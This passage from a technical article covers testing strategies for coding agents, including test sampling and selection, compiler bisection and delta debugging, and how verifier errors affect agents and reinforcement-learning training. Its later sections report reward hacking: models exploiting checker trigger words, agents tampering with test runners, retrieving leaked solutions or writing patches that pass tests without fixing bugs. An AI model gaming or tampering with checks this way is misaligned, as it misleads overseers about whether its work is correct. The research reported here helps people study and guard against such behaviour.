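So the map may have prevented one or two disasters, but these data don't show that it reduced ordinary regressions. A 10% random sample would almost certainly have caught both too, because every test failed in each case.

The agent also submitted patches less often with the map. Alonso and colleagues suggest that it withheld patches when the map indicated a risk. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the middle column, where the agent submitted almost as few patches without any map.

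A second trial used another model and harness on 25 tasks. The agent solved eight with the map and six without, and broke no tests either way, so this trial provides no evidence about whether the map reduces regressions. Alonso and colleagues did no significance tests. They note that reading the code without running it misses some connections. For example, a program may select which function to call only when it runs, or replace one function with another, and the map then lacks the link between the test and the code it uses.

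#### Recording which code each test runs

PerfAgent avoids that problem by using pytest-testmon, an add-on for Python's most common test program, to record the code that each test executes. After an edit, the add-on selects the tests that executed the changed code. Each time the agent submits a patch, PerfAgent rebuilds the library, runs the selected tests and returns any failures. The agent can submit up to five times per task.

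Deng and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency-Lite, which ask an agent to make a library faster without changing what it does. Depending on the library, selection reduced the number of tests by 66 to 99% on GSO and by 47 to 98% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. For pandas, a large data analysis library, the average on SWE-fficiency-Lite fell from about 165,000 tests to 32,000.

They also ran the system with GPT-5.1 and different kinds of feedback. The timing feedback showed the agent how fast its code was, and the profiler showed where the program spent its time. The table gives the share of tasks in which the final code passed the benchmark's own correctness tests.

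| Feedback to the agent | Correct on GSO | Correct on SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 91.2% | 80% |
| Timing and selected tests | 96.1% | 93% |
| Timing and profiler | 95.1% | 83% |
| Timing, profiler and selected tests | 96.1% | 90% |

Test feedback clearly helped on SWE-fficiency-Lite. On GSO, it added five points without the profiler and one point with it. Each benchmark has only about 100 tasks, and each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be chance. The comparison shows that running selected tests is better than running none, but because no version ran the full suite, it doesn't show how many regressions the selected tests missed.

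In principle, selecting tests with pytest-testmon can miss a whole class of regressions. Deng and colleagues say the selection misses none, but they also acknowledge that the add-on tracks only Python code. Many Python libraries do their most intensive computation in C or other compiled languages, and pytest-testmon may select no tests when that code changes.

This seems to have happened often. On the 36 GSO tasks for NumPy, a numerical computing library partly written in C, the add-on selected an average of 109 of about 34,500 usable tests, with a standard deviation of 614. By a rough calculation, that is possible only if one task accounts for nearly nine tenths of all the selected tests, which leaves the other 35 with about a dozen each at most. Some of the 99% reduction therefore probably comes from the add-on missing relevant tests. The benchmarks' own tests at the end still covered the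 compiled code, so these omissions did not inflate the scores in the table.

For a compiler, choosing tests by what changed would probably save less. Every test program passes through the parser, the type checker and the code generator, so an edit to code that all the tests use would select almost the whole suite. Selection works better for edits to narrow features. A team can also run a fixed random sample alongside the selected tests, because a random choice doesn't depend on a map from code to tests, which may be incomplete.

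### The full suite before a merge

Both methods let some regressions through, and in a shared project these accumulate. Suppose one change in ten breaks a single test. Over 1,000 changes, 100 tests break, and the agents catch about ten of them by running their own 10% samples before the changes reach the shared code.

Other agents will run into many of the remaining 90. With 16 agents and fixed samples, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the other 15 has a given test in its sample. By the time another agent finds the failure, the agent that caused it may have started a new session with no memory of the change, and the agent that finds it must first work out that its own edit didn't cause it.

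To deal with regressions late in his project, Carlini added continuous integration, a system that automatically builds and tests every change, and stricter rules for commits. He doesn't say whether the system ran the full suite or how many bad changes it stopped. Regressions remained a problem. Some may have got past the checks, perhaps because no test covered them, or the agents may have kept proposing changes that the checks rejected.

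If agents normally run only a sample of the tests, the full suite should run on the merged code. Two changes can each pass alone but fail together, for example if one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name.

The system should also compare results test by test. A rule such as "at least 99% must pass" accepts a change that repairs five tests and breaks five others. A better rule is to reject any change that makes a previously passing test fail. This check should run on the server that holds the shared code, where an agent can't skip it to save time.

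Such a gate can become a bottleneck. Carlini's project had about 140 sessions a day. If each session had ended with one merge and the server had tested the merges one at a time, each full run would have had to finish in about ten minutes. A 20-minute suite on one machine would have fallen behind. The team could have split the suite across several machines, or tested a few changes together and retested them separately only if the combined run failed.

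### Sampling a whole benchmark

Teams face a similar choice when they change the agent itself, for example by switching to a new model or rewriting part of the harness. To check whether the agent still works as well, they can rerun a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, but each of its 500 tasks requires a complete agent session. Six full runs with the OpenHands harness each used between 335 million and 945 million tokens. The software that evaluates OpenHands can limit a run to a random sample of the tasks, such as 50 or 200, chosen with a fixed seed.

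A team runs a sample of tasks to estimate the share of all tasks that the agent solves. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such estimates are in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, using 31,779 recorded agent sessions from 58 benchmark runs. They chose samples using earlier runs, then compared each sample's score on later runs with the full scores of those runs.

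They compared three main ways of choosing the tasks. The simplest is a purely random sample. The second groups tasks by how many earlier runs solved them, then draws at random from each group in proportion to its size, so the sample has about the same mix of easy and hard tasks as the full set. The third uses the same groups but picks the tasks closest to their group's average instead of drawing at random. To find those tasks, it converts the record of each earlier session into a list of numbers that represents what the agent did.

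The table shows errors in percentage points when the model or settings change within the same harness, and when the harness changes. The typical error is an average over later runs, and the worst case is the largest error on any of them. For the two random methods, the worst-case columns show the error for an ordinary draw, then for one worse than 95% of draws.

| Tasks in the sample | Method | New model: typical error | New model: worst case | New harness: typical error | New harness: worst case |
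|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Random | 10.9 | 20.2 (unlucky: 33.0) | 10.5 | 21.8 (unlucky: 33.8) |
| 5% | Random within groups | 7.5 | 14.4 (unlucky: 23.8) | 6.3 | 14.3 (unlucky: 22.2) |
| 5% | Closest to group average | 6.8 | 12.9 | 5.9 | 13.8 |
| 10% | Random | 7.3 | 13.8 (unlucky: 22.4) | 7.2 | 15.0 (unlucky: 23.2) |
| 10% | Random within groups | 5.0 | 9.6 (unlucky: 15.9) | 4.2 | 9.6 (unlucky: 14.9) |
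| 10% | Closest to group average | 4.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 9.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from grouping the tasks by past results, which requires only a record of which tasks earlier runs solved. Grouping them by software project hardly helped. The third method lowers the typical error only a little further. Its main advantage is that it always picks the same tasks for the same history, so it can't produce an unlucky draw. In one extreme case, the model Kimi K2 had solved all 12 tasks in a 5% sample drawn from the groups, so its estimated success rate was 100%, when the true rate was 43%. The third method estimated 42%.

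That protection takes more work, because a team needs the full records of earlier sessions and has to remove, partly by hand, words such as "passed" that reveal the result. When the harness changed and the sample was 20 or 30% of the tasks, the third method's typical error was no longer lower than that of random draws within groups. Ayyad and colleagues say the method can be used with one earlier full run, but they recommend at least three.

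The samples in this experiment were also very small. The researchers built 1,000 artificial benchmarks of 250 tasks each from the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so a 10% sample had about 25 tasks. A random sample's error depends mostly on how many tasks it has, and much less on what percentage of the benchmark they make up. A team that draws 50 of the full 500 tasks should expect errors about 30% smaller than with 25.

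Even so, an error of three to five points is as large as many of the differences between harnesses that other researchers have measured. A small sample can reveal that an update has seriously damaged an agent, but it can't reliably estimate a change of two points. Running the old and new versions on the same tasks should help, because tasks that happen to be easy are probably easy for both versions. Carlini's agents kept their samples for the same reason. Ayyad and colleagues measured only the error in each score, so their data don't show how much of it cancels out in such a comparison.

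Token use is roughly proportional to sample size. A 10% sample used 10% of the tokens on average, but individual samples used about 6% to 15% because some tasks used hundreds of times as many tokens as others. Ayyad and colleagues suggest running all the tests at regular intervals, such as before each weekly release, and a small sample for the changes in between. They also advise a full run after switching to a new harness, since the old records may no longer reflect how the agent works.

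## Finding the fault inside one very large test

Sampling works on a suite of many tests, each with its own result. Such a suite also made it easy to divide the work among Carlini's agents, because each agent could pick a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different small open-source project, such as SQLite, Redis or Lua, to compile. All 16 agents got stuck when they moved on to the Linux kernel.

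The kernel has thousands of source files, but as a test it gives only one result, pass or fail. A kernel that crashes early also hides every bug that would have appeared later. Every agent therefore hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. The lock files helped little, presumably because there was only one task to claim. Better coordination alone would have left 15 agents waiting while one fixed the only visible bug. *Parallel subagents*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides that discusses this case, concludes that each agent needs its own failure or component to work on, and that telling them all to "fix the compiler" doesn't divide the work.

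### Mixing two compilers

Carlini solved this by using GCC, the compiler that normally builds Linux, as a trusted reference. This works because a C compiler translates each source file separately into an object file, and a linker joins the object files into one program. If two compilers follow the same conventions, such as where a function finds its arguments, the linker can join object files from both.

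The new test script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files built with the agents' compiler. If it failed, the script could switch some of those files to GCC and try again, until few enough remained to identify the one causing the failure.

*CCC vs GCC* (2026), an outside test of the finished compiler, counted 2,844 C files in a standard build of Linux 6.9. If exactly one of them is bad, each build can halve the number of suspects, from 2,844 to 1,422, 711, 356, 178, 89, 45, 23, 12, 6, 3, 2 and finally 1. That takes at most 12 builds, whereas testing the files one by one could take thousands. Carlini doesn't say how many files his script moved at a time, but a halving search needs only a few lines of Python:

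```
def find_culprit(files, works_with):
    # works_with(s): new compiler for the files in s, GCC for the rest
    while len(files) > 1:
        half = files[:len(files) // 2]
        files = files[len(half):] if works_with(half) else half
    return None if works_with(files) else files[0]
```

The last line compiles only the suspect file with the new compiler, to confirm that this one file breaks the kernel. The agent should receive only the file's name, so that the search takes one turn of its conversation instead of a dozen.

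In the same outside test, a full GCC build took 73 minutes on a machine with six virtual processors, so 12 builds would take nearly 15 hours. Most of that work is unnecessary, because trials can reuse object files that are already compiled. Google's older tool *run_bisect.py* looks for the object files that a faulty compiler got wrong in Android and ChromeOS, and it can also use a boot test as its check. A companion script from Chromium OS (2020) stores the object files from the good and bad compilers in two folders. Each trial picks files from the two folders, links them and boots the result. When an agent changes the new compiler, only that compiler's folder has to be rebuilt. Google's tool also saves its state after every step, which would suit agents whose sessions may end mid-search.

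The check has to include linking and starting the kernel. In *CCC vs GCC*, the new compiler translated all 2,844 files without an error, but the linker then reported about 40,784 errors, because the compiler had written incorrect entries for some of the kernel's internal tables.

### Different bugs for different agents

The method helps a team of agents because an unfinished compiler gets many files wrong, and different random subsets contain different faulty files. If the compiler got only one file wrong, all 16 agents would still find that same file.

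Suppose 20 of the 2,844 files are bad. A random subset with half of all files almost certainly contains several of them, so its build fails and we learn very little from it. A subset of about 97 files, or 3.4%, fails half the time. This is a good reason to compile most of the kernel with GCC at first. The subsets can grow as the agents fix bugs. When only two bad files are left, a subset with 29% of the files fails half the time.

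If each of the 16 agents gets one of the 20 bad files at random, together they find about 11 different ones. The script should shuffle each agent's files beforehand, because the function always returns the first bad file in its list. Shuffling alone would send agents to different files, but a small subset also gives each agent the reachable goal of writing a kernel that works with all of its files.

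The script can also divide the files into 16 groups of about 178, so that no two agents have the same file. Finding one bad file in a group then takes at most eight builds. Several agents may still work on the same bug, because a compiler that mistranslates a common construct may spoil hundreds of files. Before starting on a fix, an agent should therefore retest its file with the latest shared version of the compiler.

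An agent's group may contain several bad files, and halving finds only one at a time. Bentley, Briggs and colleagues solved this in *Multi-Level Analysis of Compiler-Induced Variability and Performance Tradeoffs* (2018) for scientific programs whose numerical results change when the compiler optimises them more aggressively. Their tool, FLiT, links files from a trusted and a suspect compilation, finds one culprit by halving, sets it aside and searches again until the remaining files give the right result. The number of runs needed to find k culprits among N files is roughly proportional to k log N. FLiT can then search within a file for the function responsible.

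In one gas simulation, FLiT needed 14 runs and 40 minutes to find a fault that had taken people two weeks to find by hand. Bentley and colleagues also made 4,376 small changes to the arithmetic of another program. FLiT located every change that affected the result, in an average of 15 runs.

The tool assumes that each culprit causes an error on its own. To check this at the end, it compiles only the culprits with the suspect settings and tests whether the error is as large as it was when all the files used those settings. A kernel that fails to start has no error size to compare, but a harness can use the new compiler for everything except the culprits. If that kernel still fails, the list of culprits is incomplete.

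### Files that fail only together

Carlini's agents ran into this limit. After they had dealt with the files that failed individually, some pairs of files still failed together, even though each file worked on its own.

He gives no example, but suppose one file calls a function in another and passes it a small number in a large register. The new compiler's code for the call leaves random data in the unused part of the register, and its code for the function assumes that this part is zero. GCC's code for the call clears the unused part, and its code for the function ignores it. The kernel then fails only if the new compiler compiles both files.

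If a test fails only when two particular files are both included, halving misses the pair when the files fall into different halves, because each half works. Splitting the files into more groups misses it in the same way whenever the two files are in different groups. Small random subsets rarely reveal the pair. If each subset contains 5% of the files, only about one in 400 includes both.

Carlini used delta debugging for these cases. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, developed it to shrink a failing input to the parts that cause the failure. The method starts with a set of changes that together turn a working run into a failing one. For the kernel, each change means compiling one file with the new compiler instead of GCC. The basic algorithm, ddmin, works as follows:

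1. Split the files into n parts of about equal size, starting with n = 2, and test each part alone. If a part fails, keep only that part and start again with n = 2.
2. If no part fails, test all the files except the first part, then all except the second, and so on. If one of these larger sets fails, drop the part it leaves out and continue with n − 1 parts, but at least two.
3. If none of them fails, double n and repeat, until each part is a single file.
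4. Stop when each part is a single file and no test in steps 1 and 2 fails.

Suppose there are eight files and the kernel fails only when the new compiler handles both 3 and 6. The search then takes 16 builds if the harness remembers earlier results:

| Build | Files from the new compiler | Kernel | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–4, then 5–8 | works both times | split into four parts |
| 3–6 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 in turn | works each time | leave out one part at a time |
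| 7 | 3–8 | fails | drop 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | works | leave out another part |
| 9 | 3–6 | fails | drop 7 and 8 |
| 10–13 | 3, 4, 5 and 6 in turn | works each time | leave out one file at a time |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | works | leave out another file |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | fails | drop 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | fails | drop 5 and stop |

If the harness assumes that any part of a working set also works, it can skip builds 3 to 6 and 10 to 13, which leaves eight builds to run.

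Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of the paper, proves that the result is always 1-minimal, meaning that the failure disappears if you switch any single file back to GCC. A smaller failing set may still exist, because the algorithm doesn't try every combination. In the worst case, it needs n² + 3n tests for n files, or about 8 million for the kernel. If a single file causes the failure and every set that contains it fails, the algorithm needs at most 2 log₂ n tests, or about 23.

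A faster variant, dd, keeps one set of files that works and one that fails, and narrows the difference between them by growing the first and shrinking the second. If every build clearly works or fails, dd needs about as many builds as ordinary halving and ends with a single file that breaks an otherwise working kernel. If the fault comes from a pair of files, this file is one of them. A second search finds the other by always compiling the first file with the new compiler. About 24 builds are therefore enough to find one faulty pair among some four million.

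Zeller had a 755-character C program that crashed GCC. The basic algorithm took 731 tests to cut it to 77 characters. The faster variant took 59 tests to find two characters whose removal stopped the crash, but it left the rest of the program in place, so the programmer had more code to read.

### What the method requires

The search needs a working reference, interchangeable parts, and a test that gives the same result every time. Before starting, the script should confirm that the kernel works when built entirely with GCC and fails when built entirely with the new compiler. If the all-GCC kernel fails, the search has no working reference, and any file it identifies may not be the cause.

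A less obvious error in GCC does limited harm here, because the script only checks whether the kernel works and never compares the new compiler's output with GCC's. If the check misses a GCC bug, the agents don't have to copy it, as they would if the test required identical output. The kernel may also rely on behaviour that GCC provides but the C standard does not guarantee. The search would then report a fault in the new compiler even though the standard allows its behaviour, but an agent that has to build Linux must still change that behaviour.

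Mixing files from two compilers can itself cause failures. If the new compiler arranges the fields of a data structure differently from GCC, a kernel built entirely with either compiler may work, but one built with both may fail. Bentley and colleagues call such mixed programs "Frankenbinaries". The mismatch would have been a real bug for Carlini, who wanted a GCC-compatible compiler, but a false alarm for a project without that requirement. Such failures also break the assumption behind skipping builds, because compiling a second file with the new compiler can make the failure disappear.

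A kernel can also fail for different reasons in different builds, and a search that treats all failures alike may start with one bug and end with another. Zeller tested this with flex, a Unix program that crashed on long random input. The algorithm reduced the input to 2,121 characters when any crash counted, but only to 6,749 when the crash had to happen at the same place in the program. Switching between bugs does little harm if an agent has to fix them all anyway, but an agent checking its own fix should also compare the error message.

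Flaky results do more damage, because a single wrong result sends the search permanently into the wrong half. If each result has a 5% chance of being wrong, all 12 are right only 54% of the time. Starting each kernel up to three times and taking the majority result raises this to about 92%, and the script doesn't have to rebuild the kernel between starts.

If the compiler bug itself is intermittent, the script should count any crash as a failure instead of taking a majority vote. A kernel that crashes in one of every ten starts would pass a vote of three about 97% of the time, and the script needs 22 starts for a 90% chance of seeing it crash. Counting any crash as a failure works only if the all-GCC kernel never crashes. FLiT avoids the problem by requiring programs that always give the same result, and Bentley and colleagues suggest first removing the source of randomness or recording one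 run and replaying it.

### When there is no trusted reference

Most projects have no equivalent of GCC, but an earlier version of the same program can serve as the reference for anything that used to work. The script then searches the history of changes instead of the files. If the kernel worked 500 changes ago and fails now, nine tests are enough to find the change that broke it, because each test halves the number of suspects. *BISCEPTER* (2026) shortens this search by using records of past bugs to choose which version to test next. On three large systems, it needed an average of 26% fewer steps than plain halving. Half of the bugs came from the most recent 0.69% of changes, so testing the middle of the history first is often wasteful.

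A compiler can also serve as its own reference if it has a simpler, trusted mode. In the gas simulation, the results were right at one optimisation level and wrong at the next, so FLiT could compare the two. Such a comparison can find faults in the optimiser but not in code that both modes share. It would not have worked with the optimisation options of Carlini's compiler. *CCC vs GCC* reports that the compiler produced identical SQLite programs with optimisation off and on.

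Shrinking an input needs no reference program when the failure is obvious, such as a crash. Zeller needed only the failing C program and an empty file, which GCC handled without trouble. Shrinking also helps after a search has found a bad kernel file, which may be thousands of lines long. However, *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) found that plain delta debugging, which cuts arbitrary pieces out of the code, typically left C programs that were too large or invalid. An agent that receives an invalid program may spend its session on a compiler bug that doesn't exist.

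## Why small errors in the verifier matter so much

An invalid test program makes a correct compiler look broken. This is a false fail, where the verifier rejects correct work, as opposed to a false pass, where it accepts wrong work. Carlini wants a nearly perfect verifier, but how close to perfect it has to be depends mostly on how hard the task is.

### Retrying until something passes

Suppose an agent attempts a task repeatedly until the verifier accepts a solution. Each attempt is correct with probability s. The verifier accepts a wrong solution with probability f, the false-pass rate, and rejects a correct one with probability m, the false-fail rate. Assume for now that the attempts are independent.

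An attempt ends the search if it is correct and the verifier accepts it, which has probability s(1 − m), or if it is wrong and the verifier accepts it anyway, which has probability (1 − s)f. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is therefore

s(1 − m) / (s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f)

Take a verifier that never rejects correct work (m = 0) but accepts one wrong solution in 20 (f = 5%):

| Chance that an attempt is correct (s) | Accepted solutions that are correct, with f = 5% | False-pass rate needed for 95% correct |
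|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 83% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 51% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 17% | 0.05% |

The middle column describes the same verifier in every row. When s is 1%, the agent makes 99 wrong attempts for every correct one, and about five of the 99 pass. For small s, the verifier accepts roughly f/s wrong solutions for each correct one, so f has to be small compared with s. A team that moves its agent to harder tasks needs a better verifier, even if the old one worked well.

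More retries don't solve this. For a task with s = 1%, this is how the search ends if the agent gives up after a set number of attempts:

| Attempts allowed | Correct solution, perfect verifier | Correct solution, f = 5% | Wrong solution, f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 83% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 17% | 83% |

With the imperfect verifier, extra attempts make the agent more likely to find a solution that passes, but an accepted solution still has only a 17% chance of being correct.

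*Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl et al., 2024) describes this limit for models that retry programming problems until the tests pass. It examines the unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems whose tests cover only part of what a correct program must do. According to the summary in Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), false passes limit the accuracy these models can reach, however much computing they use.

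Even a low error rate adds up over a long project. With s = 50% and f = 1%, 99% of accepted changes are correct, but the chance that 100 accepted changes are all correct is 37%. Later sessions then build on the undetected errors.

An average false-pass rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across tasks. Suppose again that s is 1% and that f averages 5% over many tasks. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong solutions on every task, 17% of accepted solutions are correct. But if it accepts every solution on one task in 20 and makes no errors on the rest, about 95% are correct, because the errors are confined to those few tasks. Real test suites are probably somewhere in between. Zhang notes that a suite that misses a particular wrong program misses it every time, so its errors tend to concentrate on certain tasks.

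### When the agent reads the failure messages

A coding agent's attempts are not independent, because the agent reads why the last one failed and edits the code until that failure goes away. This often raises s, since the failure message may point to a real bug. But it can also raise f, because the agent is now editing to satisfy the tests.

Suppose a compiler fails a test that shifts −16 right by two places and expects −4. The agent can fix shifts of negative numbers in general, or it can fix a narrow case that includes this one and leave the others wrong. Either edit makes the test pass, so an agent that isn't trying to cheat may still make the narrow fix without knowing it.

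The outcome depends on whether s or f rises faster. Suppose the agent makes no progress, so s stays at 5%, while f starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt. A solution accepted on the first attempt then has an 84% chance of being correct, compared with 51% on the fifth and 34% on the tenth. If an agent has seemed stuck for a long time and then suddenly passes, someone should probably check how it passed.

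The false-pass rate also depends on which model writes the patches. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models for patches that pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. On 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the real fix. With the same prompt and tests, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one on 57.8%. Some of these differences were minor, but on 21.8% of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patch mishandled an input described in the bug report.

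The models were looking for such gaps and had seen part of the real fix, so these figures don't show how often an agent ends up with a wrong patch in ordinary work. A stronger model also solves more tasks without exploiting gaps. Still, a team can't assume that a verifier's false-pass rate measured with one model will hold for the next.

### When the verifier rejects correct work

Occasional false fails do little harm if the agent tries again. With s and f both at 5%, a false-fail rate of 20% lowers the share of accepted solutions that are correct from 51% to 46%, and the agent needs about one more attempt on average.

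But this assumes that the verifier rejects correct solutions at random. A wrong test usually rejects every correct solution, so m is 100% for that task and only a false pass can end the search. An agent that has written correct code may keep trying until its time runs out, or change the code until it passes the wrong test.

*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) mentions tests that require a spelling mistake in the output, so an agent that spells the word correctly fails. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) lists other causes of false fails, including wrong reference answers, tests that contradict each other, and checks that accept only one way of writing the code.

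People easily mistake a false fail for a failure of the agent. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which agents restore old scientific software or write engineering programs from a specification. Of the 28 defects they found in their own verifiers, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. They had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

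False fails may not be twelve times as common as false passes, because the researchers may have missed more of the false passes. People are likely to investigate when a strong model fails, whereas a false pass looks like a success.

The Qwen Team also found that unclear instructions and tests that didn't match the instructions were much more common among the tasks its model never solved. An impossible task may therefore look like a hard one, and a team can waste a lot of computing on it. None of these studies measured how often agents damage correct code to satisfy a wrong test.

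### Random errors in training

Most experiments that deliberately vary verifier quality study model training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each task several times and a verifier scores the attempts. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average. Verifier errors matter for a different reason in training because training changes the model itself, while a working coding agent changes only its code and conversation.

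With purely random errors, a correct attempt earns an average reward of 1 − m and a wrong one earns f. The algorithm compares attempts with each other, so what matters is the difference between the two:

J = 1 − f − m

If J is positive, correct attempts still earn more reward on average than incorrect ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified version of this training and predicts that the model learns if J is above zero, makes no progress at zero and gets worse below it. Above zero, verifier errors mostly affect how fast the model learns.

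A verifier can therefore be good enough for training but too inaccurate for accepting finished work. With f and m both at 20%, J is 0.6, so the model should still learn. But if an agent retries a task with s = 1% until this verifier accepts a solution, only 4% of the accepted solutions are correct. Random errors partly cancel out over many training attempts, whereas an agent that retries until it gets a pass stops at the first one, even if it is false.

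Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of verifier errors by training Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems, each with three tests. With a set probability, they reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts at a problem. They then evaluated the trained models on 90 other problems, using unaltered test results.

The model trained without errors passed 89.0% of the tests on average. With error rates of up to 20%, the average stayed within one percentage point of that. It was two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is still possible at that rate.

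The kind of random error also mattered. At a 10% error rate, reversing whole groups left the final score almost unchanged, but reversing individual test results lowered it from 88.4% to 85.2%. The size of that drop is uncertain because only two runs reversed individual results. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted their results. The best score was 90.0% with real tests, 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter model, and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter model.

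Other experiments show less tolerance. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the verifier gave reversed rewards on 30% of questions, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Qwen2.5-7B, in the same study, reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also finds that claims of noise tolerance hold only under certain conditions, including the choice of training algorithm.

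More compute may not make up for the errors either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school math problems, deliberately adding errors to the verifier and giving the models more attempts per problem. The accuracy gap caused by the errors persisted even with much more compute.

### Errors a model can find and repeat

In all of these experiments with random errors, the model can't make a false pass more likely. In real verifiers, errors usually depend on what the model writes. If a model can learn to trigger an error that gives a false pass, training rewards it for doing so. Earning a pass by exploiting the verifier instead of doing the task is called reward hacking.

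In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B using checkers with different faults. The percentages come from Gupta and Joshi's summary, which gives 85.6% for training with a correct checker.

| Fault in the checker | Result of training |
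|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Slower learning, usually similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | The model drops the format and then catches up |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

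When the checker accepted near misses, its false-pass rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every attempt then earned the full reward, so the model could no longer learn from comparing attempts. The model's arithmetic didn't get worse, because getting close to the right answer still requires mostly correct arithmetic.

The two trigger words had different effects because the model learned a different habit with each. It could open with "Certainly" and then work out the sum as usual. To include "python", it started writing Python-like code that never ran, followed by a made-up result. Training rewarded this over actual calculation, and the model lost its ability to do the sums.

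The damage depended on how often the model already used the trigger and how much extra reward it earned by using it. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The overall error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. A fault that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more mistakes, only stopped further improvement.

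Occasional checks by a perfect verifier helped only partly. Gupta and Joshi report that using one at every tenth step was enough to turn an early stop into a delay. Egashira and colleagues had to use one at every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

Models also learned to avoid false fails. When the checker rejected correct answers written in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. This did little harm in arithmetic, but the same pressure could lead a coding agent to change a program's correct behaviour because a test wrongly rejects it.

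Researchers have seen reward hacking that exploited faults they didn't plant. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the language model judging the answers tended to accept certain openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which led the judging model to accept wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this behavior.

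Coding agents that take shortcuts don't always pass. The Qwen Team examined its agent's runs in environments from which the team had already removed some known leaks. On average, 60% of runs passed. The pass rate was 72% among the 4% of runs in which the agent retrieved material that contained the solution, but only 41% among the 8% in which it tampered with the program that ran the tests. Agents may tamper mainly when they are already stuck, so these figures don't show that tampering lowers the chance of a pass. They do suggest that access to solutions needed attention first, because training strengthens the shortcuts that earn rewards.

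### Training on real test suites

A test suite accepts the same wrong programs every time, so its errors are not random, but a model may still be unable to exploit them. Zhang tested this by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks with either the original tests, about three per task, or a replacement set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each set was used for five runs of 400 steps.

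The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new problems, though, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75. False passes did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and again found no substantial loss.

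This differs from the "python" case, probably because each gap in the tests rewarded a particular mistake on a particular task, whereas "python" worked on every question. But *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) varied how many multiplication problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the false-pass rate fixed, and found that sharing can suppress reward hacking as well as amplify it. Zhang's models were also small and the training was short, so a larger model might still learn to exploit such gaps.

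Zhang's result also doesn't justify relying on weak tests to accept finished programs. About 48% of the 2,821 false passes in the main experiment were programs with real bugs. The rest failed the stronger tests for other reasons, such as faults in the tests themselves. The bugs hardly affected what the model learned, but they would have ended up in the software of any team that used the accepted programs.

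Gupta and Joshi write that no one has yet studied how verifier errors affect the training of agents on long tasks, though a few works come close. *Dose–response of verifier flaws in synthetic agentic RL environments* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, deliberately made some training verifiers too permissive. Abrich (2026) reports in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* that making half of the verifiers too permissive lowered the agents' true capability by 7 points.

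*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* reports a similar effect from faults that nobody planted. An agent trained on 3,500 tasks drawn at random from an unfiltered collection had a clearly lower average score across four benchmarks than the paper's own model. Some of the unfiltered tasks leaked their answers or lacked necessary checks, and others rejected correct solutions. The unfiltered collection may also have had a different mix of tasks, so bad verifiers may not explain the whole gap.

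The Qwen Team first tried removing bad tasks. It built its training tasks from real changes on GitHub and required each verifier to fail before the real fix and pass after it. A model then judged whether each task's instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

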